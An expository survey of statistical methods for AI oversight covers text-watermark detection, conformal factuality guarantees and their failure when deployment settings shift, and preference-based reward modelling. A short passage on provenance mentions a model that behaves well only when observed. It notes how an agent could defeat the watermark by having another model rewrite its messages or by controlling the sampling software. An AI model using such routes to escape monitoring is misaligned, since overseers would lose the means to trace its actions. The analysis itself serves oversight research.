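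They then tested the scores on text from two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the observed rate was mostly between 4 and 6 per cent. The optimal scores missed watermarked text least often, followed by Aaronson's for the Gumbel-max scheme, as the theory predicts. But a tester has to choose Δ, and the paper leaves open how to do so when little is known about the model. In the ChatGPT sample, about 19 per cent of top tokens had a probability above 0.999, so almost any useful Δ is wrong for some of the text.

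Later attempts to improve on Aaronson's score had mixed results. In *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, Lattimore (2026) of Google DeepMind studied how many tokens a test needs when text is predictable, meaning that the average entropy per token, H, is small. For scores like Aaronson's, the number can grow like 1/H² as H shrinks. Lattimore designed a score for which the number grows roughly like 1/H in some cases, and proved that almost no test without access to the model could do better. In brief trials on real language, the new score seemed slightly worse than Aaronson's. Ma replaced the single Δ with an average over many possible token distributions. On text from two open models, this beat a simpler kind of averaging in all eight comparisons that left room for a difference, but the best existing score usually beat Ma's.

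A larger gain may come from giving the detector some information about the text. Lattimore suggests using a small language model to identify predictable tokens and leave them out of the test. If most tokens are forced and a share β are free choices between two words, the text length needed for detection would grow like 1/β instead of 1/β², so halving β would double the length rather than quadruple it. The false-alarm rate stays under control because the small model uses only the text, not the secret numbers.

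### Why the false-alarm guarantee is strong

Most statistical guarantees rest on an assumption about the world. Dobriban's refusal threshold, for example, works only if future prompts resemble past ones. A watermark test needs no sample of human writing or assumption about how people write, because the developer's software generates the numbers used in the watermark, and a person without the key can match them only by luck. A student writing in a second language therefore runs the same risk of a false alarm as a professional novelist. Few other alignment problems offer this advantage, because nobody can generate raters' preferences or next month's prompts from a secret key.

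A known null distribution also allows much stricter thresholds. Suppose a school receives 10,000 honest essays and 1,000 watermarked ones. A test with a 1 per cent error rate wrongly flags about 100 of the honest essays, and if it catches 99 per cent of the watermarked ones, about 9 per cent of the flagged essays are honest. If only 100 essays are watermarked, about half of the flagged essays are honest. The tester can instead choose a false-alarm rate of one in a million, which raises the threshold for 100 tokens from 124.7 to about 155. With two equally likely tokens at each step, power then drops to about a third, but using 200 tokens raises it to about 95 per cent. Establishing the same error rate for a detector of writing style would require testing it on millions of human essays.

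The guarantee can still fail if the tester ignores repetition. The software computes each number from the preceding tokens, so a repeated phrase produces the same numbers, and Ma lists repeated contexts among the ways the null distribution can break down. If a human text of 100 tokens consists of one ten-token phrase written ten times, each lucky match counts ten times, and the chance of exceeding 124.7 rises from 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. Scoring each repeated context only once removes most of the problem.

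A correct detection can also lead to an unfair accusation. Suppose a student writes an essay in Swahili and has Claude, Anthropic's model, translate it into English. The translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word, but the argument is the student's own. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A lower false-alarm rate doesn't help here, because even a correct detection doesn't show who came up with the argument, which is what the teacher wants to know.

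Failing to find a watermark proves even less. Lattimore's procedure returns "unknown" in that case, since predictable text can carry an arbitrarily weak signal. Anyone who runs an open model can also leave the watermark out, so the method works only if whoever generates the text cooperates.

### Green lists and SynthID-Text

Machine learning researchers built their own watermark tests while this theory was developing. The best known is the green-list scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues presented in 2023. At each step, the key and the preceding text split the vocabulary at random into a green list, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a red list. The software then adds a bonus δ to the model's internal score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. To test a text of n tokens, someone counts the green ones, S, and computes

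z = (S − nγ) / √( nγ(1 − γ) )

If half the vocabulary is green, 100 tokens of human text contain 50 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of about 62 is enough to report a watermark at a 1 per cent false positive rate. This test, which computer scientists developed, has a known null distribution for the same reason as Aaronson's.

The bonus can make the text worse because it changes the model's probabilities. Developers have mostly chosen γ and δ by trial and error. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) derives approximate formulas for the power of the test and the distortion of the model's probabilities, measured by KL divergence. A developer can use them to choose the γ and δ that give the most power at an acceptable level of distortion.

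For a 50-token text, with half the vocabulary green and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the formulas give a power of about 54 per cent with a bonus of δ = 0.5 and 97 per cent with δ = 1, assuming that dependence between tokens adds no extra variance. The distortion rises from 0.03 to 0.11 per token. The larger bonus therefore detects nearly twice as much watermarked text, with almost four times the distortion. A developer can now assess this trade-off before generating any text.

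Wang and colleagues treat all possible sets of token probabilities as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a model that is often nearly certain of the next word. Their predictions still closely tracked the observed share of green tokens across several small models and three text collections. That check allowed the predictions to be off by a constant factor, so it is better evidence for the ranking of settings than for the exact power. In the main experiments, their settings gave more power for a given distortion than the earlier methods, and they also tested whether this pattern held on the larger Gemma-2 9B.

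SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids the distortion differently from Aaronson's scheme. It draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them. In each match, the key gives each candidate a random score of 0 or 1, the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. Suppose two words are equally likely and a single match decides between two draws. Half the time the draws are different words, and the winner's average score is 0.75. The other half they are the same word, and the average is 0.5. The overall average is therefore 0.625, compared with 0.5 for human text. The full scheme uses many rounds with separate scores, and the detector combines those scores.

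Google DeepMind also tested the effect on users. It served watermarked answers to a share of Gemini's traffic, compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and found no statistically significant difference. In a controlled comparison, human raters saw no difference in quality either. Recht prefers this kind of evidence because it comes from running the system. A theorem about the pivot could not have established how watermarking affects users.

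### Testing a stream of text

The 1 per cent guarantee in the worked example holds for a single test at a length fixed in advance. A tester who checks the sum after every token and stops at the first alarm has many more chances of a false alarm, and would almost certainly get one if the text never ended.

Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, solve this with a method that resembles betting. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. The tester starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by a new e-value after each token. The running product is an e-process, M. Ville's inequality says that under the null hypothesis

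P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 0.01, the product has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 on human text, no matter how often the tester checks it or when they stop.

A simple e-value is 2Y, since Y averages one half in human text. For watermarked text with two equally likely tokens, the logarithm of the product of these e-values rises by about 0.19 per token on average. It reaches log 100 after about 24 tokens, so the tester can often stop long before the hundredth token. Stopping early also helps when someone rewrites only the later part of a document, because the opening may already provide enough evidence.

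Su and colleagues prove that, under any unbiased watermarking scheme, the average gain per token can't exceed the entropy of the token probabilities. For the 95/5 split the entropy is about 0.20, so a tester who knew the probabilities could reach 100 in roughly 23 tokens. The best bet on the pivot alone gains about 0.013 per token and takes around 350 tokens. The difference comes from not knowing the model's probabilities. In practice the tester doesn't know the best bet either, so Su and colleagues adapt the bet to the tokens already seen. They report that the method is competitive with existing tests.

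### Text that people have edited

Editing weakens the watermark by more than the share of words changed. If the software computes its numbers from the last three tokens, changing one token removes the signal from that token and the next three. Replacing every tenth token therefore removes 40 per cent of the signal. With two equally likely tokens at each step, the power of the 100-token test would fall from 99 per cent to a little under 70 per cent. Rewriting every sentence removes the watermark altogether, though Anthropic points out that the result is arguably no longer AI-generated.

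The paper on human edits in *Series B* treats an edited text as a mixture in which only some tokens still depend on the key. A sum adds noise from tokens that have lost the watermark, so the paper's method instead compares the whole distribution of Y with a uniform one and looks for an excess of very high values. Suppose a text has n tokens and the chance of any token other than the most likely one shrinks like n^(−0.4). The number of surviving tokens must then grow faster than n^0.9 for the sum to work, but only faster than n^0.7 for the other method. For a text of 10,000 tokens, those figures are about 4,000 and 630, ignoring constant factors that could matter a good deal at that length.

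For heavily edited text, then, the choice of rule could matter much more than the 10 per cent in the earlier comparison. The choice also depends on the watermark. textGrain, a new scheme designed for the European Union's rules on marking AI content, keeps some ordinary randomness even when the key is fixed, which helps the same prompt produce varied answers. Its proposed detector adds up Aaronson's scores. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that textGrain is harder to detect after editing than the Gumbel-max watermark. In the basic version of the scheme, this simple sum succeeds wherever any test can, because the text no longer contains the extra signal that a cleverer test could use. In more elaborate versions, the sum can fail where another test succeeds.

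A teacher may also want to know which parts of an essay came from a model. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is harder than detecting whether any part did. Suppose 100 of an essay's 1,000 tokens are watermarked, and the model had two equally likely choices for each of them. Flagging every token with Y above 0.95 picks out about 10 watermarked tokens and 45 human ones. The whole essay may contain enough evidence to conclude with confidence that a model wrote part of it, even though hardly any single token has enough evidence to be classified on its own.

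Blanchet and colleagues prove that no rule that classifies each token by its own pivot can reliably separate all watermarked tokens from the rest. Such a rule can still find some watermarked tokens with few mistakes when enough of them are rare words, because the watermark selects a rare word only if its number is extremely close to 1. Their method, SPOT, uses the data to set a threshold for such values. A continuous watermarked passage is easier to find than scattered watermarked tokens, because other methods can pool evidence from neighbouring tokens.

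### What the deployed detectors do

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026 to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies had until 2 December to make older models comply. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI had implemented Aaronson's scheme internally but was focusing mainly on images and audio.

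Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks. The watermarks of six older ones may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Regulators, journalists, independent researchers, educational organisations and some others can apply to use the detector. Most people can't use it, as Stellman pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (November 2026).

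There is no public evidence that these detectors use the optimal scores. According to Lattimore's analysis, SynthID-Text uses a kind of score that cannot be close to optimal in theory. Ma describes another detector for SynthID-Text, which estimates how likely each pattern of scores is with and without a watermark and returns a probability that the text has one. In its two explanations, Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate or say which score its detector uses. The missing error rate matters more than whether the score is optimal, because Aaronson's simple sum works well on real text.

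Anthropic also says that a match lets someone assign a probability that Claude generated the text. Doing so requires an assumption about how common Claude's writing is among the texts being tested, because the key alone gives only the probability of such a good match if Claude had no part in the text. An outside researcher with access to the detector could at least check its false-alarm rate directly by running it on many essays written before Claude existed.

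### Provenance and alignment

A watermark can help show where a text came from, but not whether a model behaves as people want, because it marks helpful and dangerous answers in the same way. It is better understood as a tool for the people who oversee AI systems. Li and colleagues mention keeping machine-written text out of future training data, and Su and colleagues want to distinguish human from AI actions when autonomous agents work online.

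The watermark is useful to researchers who worry that a model behaves well only when observed. The sampling software adds it after the model has computed its probabilities, so it works whether or not the model recognises a test. It would still fail if a capable agent had another model rewrite its messages, or gained control of the sampling software. The watermark is also weakest in code and short commands, which make up much of such an agent's output.

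## Whether conformal guarantees hold in deployment

To judge whether an answer is true, statisticians mostly use conformal prediction, which compares each new case with past cases that people have checked. Dobriban's chatbot, which refuses at most 5 per cent of prompts, is a simple example. The proof is short and undisputed, but there are doubts about whether new cases still resemble the checked ones once a product is in use, and whether the answers left after filtering are useful.

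### The ranking argument

In split conformal prediction, the usual version, a developer chooses a threshold using cases held out from training. For example, the developer of a model that answers multiple-choice questions might use 99 calibration questions with known answers and a target of 90 per cent.

1. Score each calibration question as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
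2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, score every possible answer in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.75, the software keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. When a model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, the user gets the first two.

Coverage is the probability that the list contains the correct answer. The proof is the same as for Dobriban's refusal threshold. If the new question and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, the correct answer's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the answer is on the list exactly when that rank is 90 or lower. For n calibration cases and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

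1 − α ≤ P(correct answer on the list) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

A bad model gets the same guarantee as a good one, but produces longer lists.

The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new questions. With 99 calibration questions, the threshold's true coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 points, and in about 6 per cent of samples it is below 85 per cent. With 1,000 questions, the typical difference is about 1 point. A stricter target of 99.9 per cent needs at least 999 checked cases, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores. An error rate of one in a million would need at least 999,999, whereas a watermark tester can reach that rate by raising a threshold.

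### Deleting claims from a written answer

Conformal prediction usually involves scoring every possible answer, which is impossible for open-ended text such as a biography of Abraham Lincoln. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead treat a vaguer answer as equivalent to a longer list of possible answers. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true whichever Kentucky farm he was born on. Their method uses GPT-4 to split an answer into separate claims, then deletes the least certain claims until what remains is probably correct.

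To measure certainty, they had GPT-4 answer the same prompt five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained each claim. Suppose an answer makes five claims, with counts of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim with a count of 2 is false. To remove it, the software must delete every claim with a count of 2 or less, including the true claim with a count of 1. The prompt's score is the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim, which here is 2. With 99 checked prompts and a 90 per cent target, the 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off for new answers. By the ranking argument, a new answer then has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing no false claims.

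Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts by hand in each of three datasets.

| Task | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions typed into Google | about 75% | about 15 points higher | about three quarters |
| Mathematics problems | about 75% | about 15 points higher | about 90% |

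A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but it kept his career at *The Globe and Mail* and was still useful. But the results varied a good deal because so few prompts had been checked. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

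An empty answer also counts as correct. If a filter removes all the text from 50 answers out of 100, and 40 of the other 50 contain no errors, a developer can report 90 per cent factuality. Only 80 per cent of the answers that still contain text are free of errors.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the filter on models that were given enough reference material to answer the question, so an empty answer was clearly a failure. When the factuality target was high, the filter often left nothing useful. They suggest reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, how often those answers are correct, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question.

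### Coverage for each kind of prompt

These guarantees are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over all cases. Suppose a medical chatbot has 95 per cent coverage for common conditions, which make up four fifths of its traffic, and 70 per cent for rare ones. Its marginal coverage is

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent

The chatbot meets its target, but its conditional coverage, which is coverage within one kind of case, is 70 per cent for rare conditions. People with these conditions get a faulty answer six times as often as everyone else.

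Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found the same pattern in biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. After ordinary conformal filtering, the biographies were less reliable for people whose Wikipedia pages had few visitors. Pages with fewer than 100 monthly views made up 1.5 per cent of the sample, so even complete failure on them would lower average reliability by less than 2 percentage points.

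Without strong assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual prompt and still give informative answers. Cherian and colleagues instead ask the developer to name groups in advance, and let the cut-off vary between them. They fit it by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. For groups that don't overlap, this is much like calibrating each one separately, but the regression can also handle a prompt that belongs to several groups. The result is

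P(answer meets the standard | prompt in group G) = 1 − α

for every group G that the developer named.

In the biography test, this kept coverage close to the target at every level of popularity by retaining more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. But the standard was lenient, since a biography could contain three false claims and still count as a success. The certainty scores were so poor that a stricter standard would have required deleting much of the text.

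Group guarantees also help when the mix of users changes. If rare conditions grew to half of the medical chatbot's traffic, its coverage would fall from 90 to 82.5 per cent. Overall coverage would stay at 90 per cent if each group had 90 per cent coverage. But the developer has to think of the right groups and get enough checked cases from the small ones. A random sample of 1,000 biographies would include only about 15 from the least-viewed pages.

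With a 90 per cent target, the basic filter kept an average of only 24 per cent of claims on medical questions. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39 per cent by learning how to combine four certainty scores. They then let the target vary, aiming to keep at least 70 per cent of the claims in each answer. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90 per cent guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, but a 63 per cent guarantee kept almost all of it.

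The 63 per cent is informative because, among answers with a given stated probability, about that share contained no unsupported claims. It can alert a patient to possible errors, but the patient still can't tell which part of the advice may be wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled claims as supported or unsupported by comparing them with a reference answer, so the guarantee covers agreement with those labels, including any that are wrong.

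### Selecting whole answers

A developer can also leave every answer intact and decide which ones to use, instead of deleting claims. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) give a method that selects answers while limiting the expected share of bad ones among them, and sends the rest to a human expert. They use "alignment" to mean whatever property an application requires of an output.

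One of their applications is a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The developer first trains a separate predictor to estimate whether a report will agree with a radiologist's. For each new report, the software then computes

p = (1 + number of bad calibration reports that looked at least as good) / (n + 1)

where "looked" refers to the predictor's estimate. A small p is evidence against the null hypothesis that the new report is bad. With 99 calibration reports, p is 0.01 if none of the bad ones looked as good as the new one.

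The software then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once. It sorts the p-values of m new reports, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/m, and selects the k reports with the smallest p-values. Suppose α is 5 per cent and at least 100 of 500 reports have p-values of 0.01 or less. The procedure selects all of those reports. On average, at most 1 per cent of the 500, or five reports, are bad and have p-values that low, and five is 5 per cent of 100.

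At a 5 per cent target on trivia questions, the method found about half of the good answers from Llama-2-13B-chat and almost none from OPT-13B, a weaker model. A few hundred labelled examples were usually enough. Gui and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which accepted an answer whenever the model's own estimate of being right was high enough, but it let through more bad answers than the target allowed.

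The guarantee is again an average, this time over batches, and a batch with no selections counts as having no errors. If the software selected nothing in nineteen batches out of twenty, every answer it selected in the twentieth could be bad and the average error rate would still be within the 5 per cent limit. The guarantee also depends on the definition of a good answer. An X-ray report counted as good if it matched the radiologist's on at least 12 of 14 labels, so it could get two findings wrong. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labelling can disagree with human judgement.

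### Reasoning steps and refusals

Deleting claims one at a time works badly for mathematics, where each step depends on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the earlier filter removes one of two expressions for the slope of a line but keeps the next step, which sets the two equal. Every remaining claim may be true, but readers can't follow the argument without the missing expression.

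They define an answer as coherently factual if each step follows from the question, accepted knowledge and the steps before it. GPT-4o maps which steps depend on which, and the software never keeps a step without the steps that support it. The calibration works as before, but on these connected sets of steps instead of single claims. On competition mathematics problems, the method reached 90 per cent factuality while keeping close to 80 per cent of the claims. When the researchers gave GPT the filtered solutions to complete, its error rate fell from 28 to 10 per cent at the strictest target, compared with 26 per cent using solutions from the earlier filter.

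A solution without errors may still be incomplete. At the 90 per cent target, only 64 per cent of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also report that GPT-4o struggled to map long solutions, and that its maps of biographies made no sense, because facts about a life don't follow from one another the way steps in a proof do.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, avoid editing altogether. Their software draws 20 complete answers, gives each a score by multiplying the certainty scores of its claims, and discards those below a calibrated threshold. It then picks at random from the survivors and a built-in refusal, which starts with a weight of 10 per cent. If a share z of the 20 answers survives, the chance of a refusal is

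0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9z)

This is 10 per cent when every answer survives, about 53 per cent when two survive, and 100 per cent when none do. Easy prompts therefore tend to get full answers and hard prompts tend to be refused, whereas the earlier filter shortens answers to both.

On mathematics, the earlier filter left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60 per cent. When the new method gave a solution, it was more often complete as the target rose. The biography results were less clear. An AI judge's ratings of the new method's answers fell less as the target rose, but refusals pulled its overall average below the filter's. The answers it did give were slightly less likely to be entirely factual, because refusals count as correct and can offset errors in other answers. Emmenegger and colleagues' method gives better answers at a given target, but its guarantee is no safer in deployment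 because it still requires new prompts to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts.

### When the settings change

Exchangeability can fail even if users keep asking the same questions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tests what happens when a developer calibrates a model under some settings and runs it under others. The paper varies temperature, which controls how random the output is, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

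Suppose the developer calibrated the earlier rule, which keeps any answer with a probability of at least 0.25, at a temperature of 2. For a question with two possible answers, each a single token, the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.33 and the wrong one 0.67, so the rule keeps both. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model gives them 0.06 and 0.94. The answers are still ranked in the same order, but the rule now drops the correct one.

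The audit covered eight small language models, four datasets and twelve combinations of settings. In the main test, the models ran at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit storage, and the target was 90 per cent. The largest losses were on MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark whose questions have up to ten possible answers. These are averages over the eight models:

| How the threshold was set | Coverage | Answers kept |
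|---|---|---|
| Under the same settings | 90.2% | 7.1 |
| Under other settings, on average | 63.9% | 4.0 |
| Under the worst other settings | 50.8% | 2.6 |
| On data from all settings together | 68.6% | 4.4 |
| Largest threshold from any setting | 91.9% | 7.5 |
| Two-stage repair | 97.1% | 8.6 |

A user would have trouble noticing the failures, since a shorter list suggests that the model is more confident. Even with matching settings, the valid lists still left the user with about seven possible answers to choose from.

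Coverage fell less on other datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, average coverage fell from 91 to 83 per cent, and on a dataset of phone commands it hardly changed. Some models' coverage rose. The results vary too much to predict how much coverage a particular product would lose, and the audit provides little evidence about large commercial models, whose developers may keep their settings fixed. But it shows that coverage can fall sharply even when the questions and the trained model stay the same.

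### What the repairs cost

The simplest fix is to calibrate under each combination of settings and use the largest threshold. Raising a threshold can only add answers to a list, so coverage is at least 90 per cent under every combination the developer tried. On MMLU-Pro, using the largest threshold added only 0.4 answers to the average list, probably because running at a low temperature already required one of the largest thresholds. The same threshold could add many more unnecessary answers for a model running at a higher temperature.

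The two-stage repair uses the model's probabilities to infer which settings could be in use, then takes the largest threshold among them. It must divide the permitted error between the two stages, and its lists were even longer. Calibrating on pooled data from all settings is valid when a product switches between them in stable proportions, but the guarantee holds only on average over that mixture. The table shows how poorly pooled calibration can perform under a single setting.

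For written answers, a stricter cut-off is the equivalent of a longer list. A developer who uses the strictest cut-off from several settings will delete more claims, so users get shorter or vaguer answers.

Developers who know their settings can instead recalibrate whenever the settings change. They can reuse the answer key for multiple-choice questions, but new settings produce new written answers, and someone has to check which claims in them are true. This checking takes more effort than scoring the claims, which need not require much computation. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

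These repairs cover only the conditions a developer has thought of. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the factuality guarantee failed when the data shifted or when they added distractors. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90 to 74 per cent when the same questions came with unanimous wrong answers from the models' peers.

Doula and Mühlhäuser ask researchers to state which deployment conditions they have in mind, report how coverage changes when the conditions differ, and compare their method with one designed for those conditions. These modest steps would make published guarantees easier to judge.

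### The record that would settle the matter

All these experiments used benchmarks or archived data. A record from a working product would be better evidence. Suppose a health service sets a 90 per cent target for its chatbot and, before launch, publishes the target, the groups of patients it will track and its rule for counting refusals. Each month, clinicians check a random sample of 1,000 answers that patients received. The margin of error on that month's coverage would be about 1.9 percentage points, small enough to tell 90 per cent from 85. For a group with 200 checked answers it would be about 4.2 points, so the service should oversample small groups.

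For each answer, the service should record the model version, the settings and any other text the model received, such as retrieved documents or messages from other models. Analysts could then look for the cause when coverage falls. The record should also show how often the chatbot refused, how many claims it kept and whether the remaining text answered the question, because the service could otherwise meet its coverage target by telling patients less each month.

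The most informative test would compare coverage just after calibration with coverage several months later, before anyone recalibrates. At calibration, the theory adds little, because a careful engineer who chose the lowest cut-off that worked for at least 90 per cent of 99 past prompts would also pick the 90th smallest score. Both approaches depend on later prompts resembling earlier ones. If coverage stayed near 90 per cent through a year of model updates and new users, in the small groups as well as overall, developers of similar products would have good reason to rely on the guarantee. If it fell to 80 per cent between calibrations, patients would be safer relying on the monthly checks.

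## Whether preferences form one quantity that can be estimated

Conformal methods rely on cases that someone has marked right or wrong. Nobody has an answer key for what people want, so developers estimate scores from raters' choices between pairs of responses. This works well when the choices reflect a single underlying quantity. If raters want different things, or hold values they can't trade off against one another, it is much less clear what the scores measure.

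### From choices to scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who sees responses A and B prefers A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. To estimate the scores, a developer looks for the values that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

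Σ log P(winner preferred to loser)

over all the comparisons. If raters prefer A in 75 comparisons out of 100, the best estimate of r_A − r_B is log(75/25), or about 1.1.

A language model keeps producing new responses, so a developer needs a formula that can score text no rater has seen. In the simplest version that Liu, Shi and Sun describe in their survey, the score is a weighted sum, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y). Here φ is a list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and response (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and η is the list of weights to estimate. The difference between two scores is then

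η · [φ(x, winner) − φ(x, loser)]

This turns the problem into logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, with the differences between the two responses' features as predictors.

The likelihood depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so the data can't identify the scores themselves. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the likelihood, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A poem with a score of 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax answer with a score of 2. Similarly, if both responses in every pair are in English, the data contain no information about how much raters care about language.

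A score difference also measures how predictable a choice is, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. Someone who always prefers metric units will produce a very large difference over a small matter. A 75 per cent preference for A could come from one undecided rater who picks A three times in four, or from a population in which three quarters of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

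### Acting on the fitted scores

Suppose for now that the model is correct. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly like √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons. But this measure of error gives little weight to differences that the data rarely cover. They also constructed an example with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however large n is.

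Suppose raters compare A with B a million times but compare C with A only once. If C's true chance of beating A is 30 per cent, C will win that one comparison three times in ten, and its estimated score will then be as high as the method allows. More comparisons of A with B will not correct the mistake.

To fix this, Zhu and colleagues rank responses by a cautious estimate, the lower end of a confidence interval. C's interval is very wide, so its lower end is low. The expected loss then shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, as long as the data cover the best response well. They see this as a justification for RLHF's penalty on distance from the reference model.

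In InstructGPT's training, raters ranked several responses at once, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses became six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also showed that this shortcut still leads to the right scores, though with less precision than using the probability of the whole ranking.

### Which comparisons to buy

Human judgements are expensive, so it matters which pairs raters see. Statisticians measure what a comparison can teach by its Fisher information. If p is the probability that the first response wins, and Δφ is the difference in features, the information is

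p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

The first factor is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when one response wins 99 per cent of the time, so one evenly matched comparison provides about as much information as 25 near-certain ones. For example, almost everyone prefers a correct answer to gibberish, so another comparison of the two does little to show whether their scores differ by 5 or 8.

The second factor shows which features a comparison tests. Suppose a developer can collect 100 comparisons, all at even odds, and each pair differs by one unit in either length or warmth. D-optimal design, a classical method, maximises the determinant of the total information, which makes the joint confidence region for the weights as small as possible. If all 100 comparisons test length, the determinant is 25 × 0 = 0, because the weight on warmth remains unknown. A 90–10 split gives 22.5 × 2.5, or about 56, and an even split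 gives 12.5 × 12.5, or about 156. In practice, p depends on the weights the developer is trying to estimate, so the developer has to choose comparisons in rounds.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that such designs consider how wide a confidence interval is but ignore where it lies. If the interval for a score difference runs from 0.5 to 2.5, the developer already knows which response is better. An interval from −0.2 to 0.4 is narrower but includes zero, so the winner is still unknown, and Zhao and Jun would collect a label for that comparison first. They report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic data.

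However, near-ties take many comparisons to resolve. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, establishing the winner takes about 15 comparisons when the true difference is 1, but about 1,500 when it is 0.1. If the two responses are almost equally good, users gain little from knowing which is better. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank every pair correctly, not just find the best response. More seriously, a tie may conceal disagreement. If half the raters strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, further comparisons only give a more precise estimate that the difference is zero.

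### Careless raters and different tastes

Models usually allow for differences between raters by giving each one a reliability β, which multiplies the difference between two responses' scores. With a difference of 1, a rater with β = 2 picks the higher-scoring response 88 per cent of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 62 per cent of the time. Raters with a higher β then count for more in the fit. But all raters still share one set of scores, so someone who consistently wants short answers when most people want long ones will look unreliable, and may even get a negative β, although their judgement is sound.

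Personalised reward models avoid this by letting feature weights depend on information about the rater. They can represent opposite tastes but need enough data on each kind of rater. They also produce many scores, with no rule for combining them when one response has to serve everyone.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, kept a single set of scores but estimated each rater's reliability from traits such as age and familiarity with language models. Their algorithm alternates between improving the scores and the reliability formula, and they derived confidence intervals for both. In simulations with 600 comparisons, the 95 per cent intervals for rewards contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time. With 200 comparisons, they contained it 92 to 94 per cent of the time.

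They then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons obtained from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. People aged 55 to 64 had an estimated reliability 0.283 higher than the baseline group, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. Intervals this narrow are hard to believe, because the method treats comparisons as independent even though each person supplied about 28 on average. If one person's comparisons have a correlation of even 0.1, the intervals should be nearly twice as wide. It is also doubtful that the estimates measure reliability, because a group can get a high value simply by sharing the majority's tastes.

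The intervals for individual responses are more useful. For a request to review a recent science fiction film, one model's response scored 0.494 and another's scored 0.472. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, which includes zero, so Liu, Lu and Sun called it a tie. For a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, the scores were 1.445 and −0.101. The interval ran from 0.384 to 2.708, entirely above zero, so the higher-scoring response clearly won.

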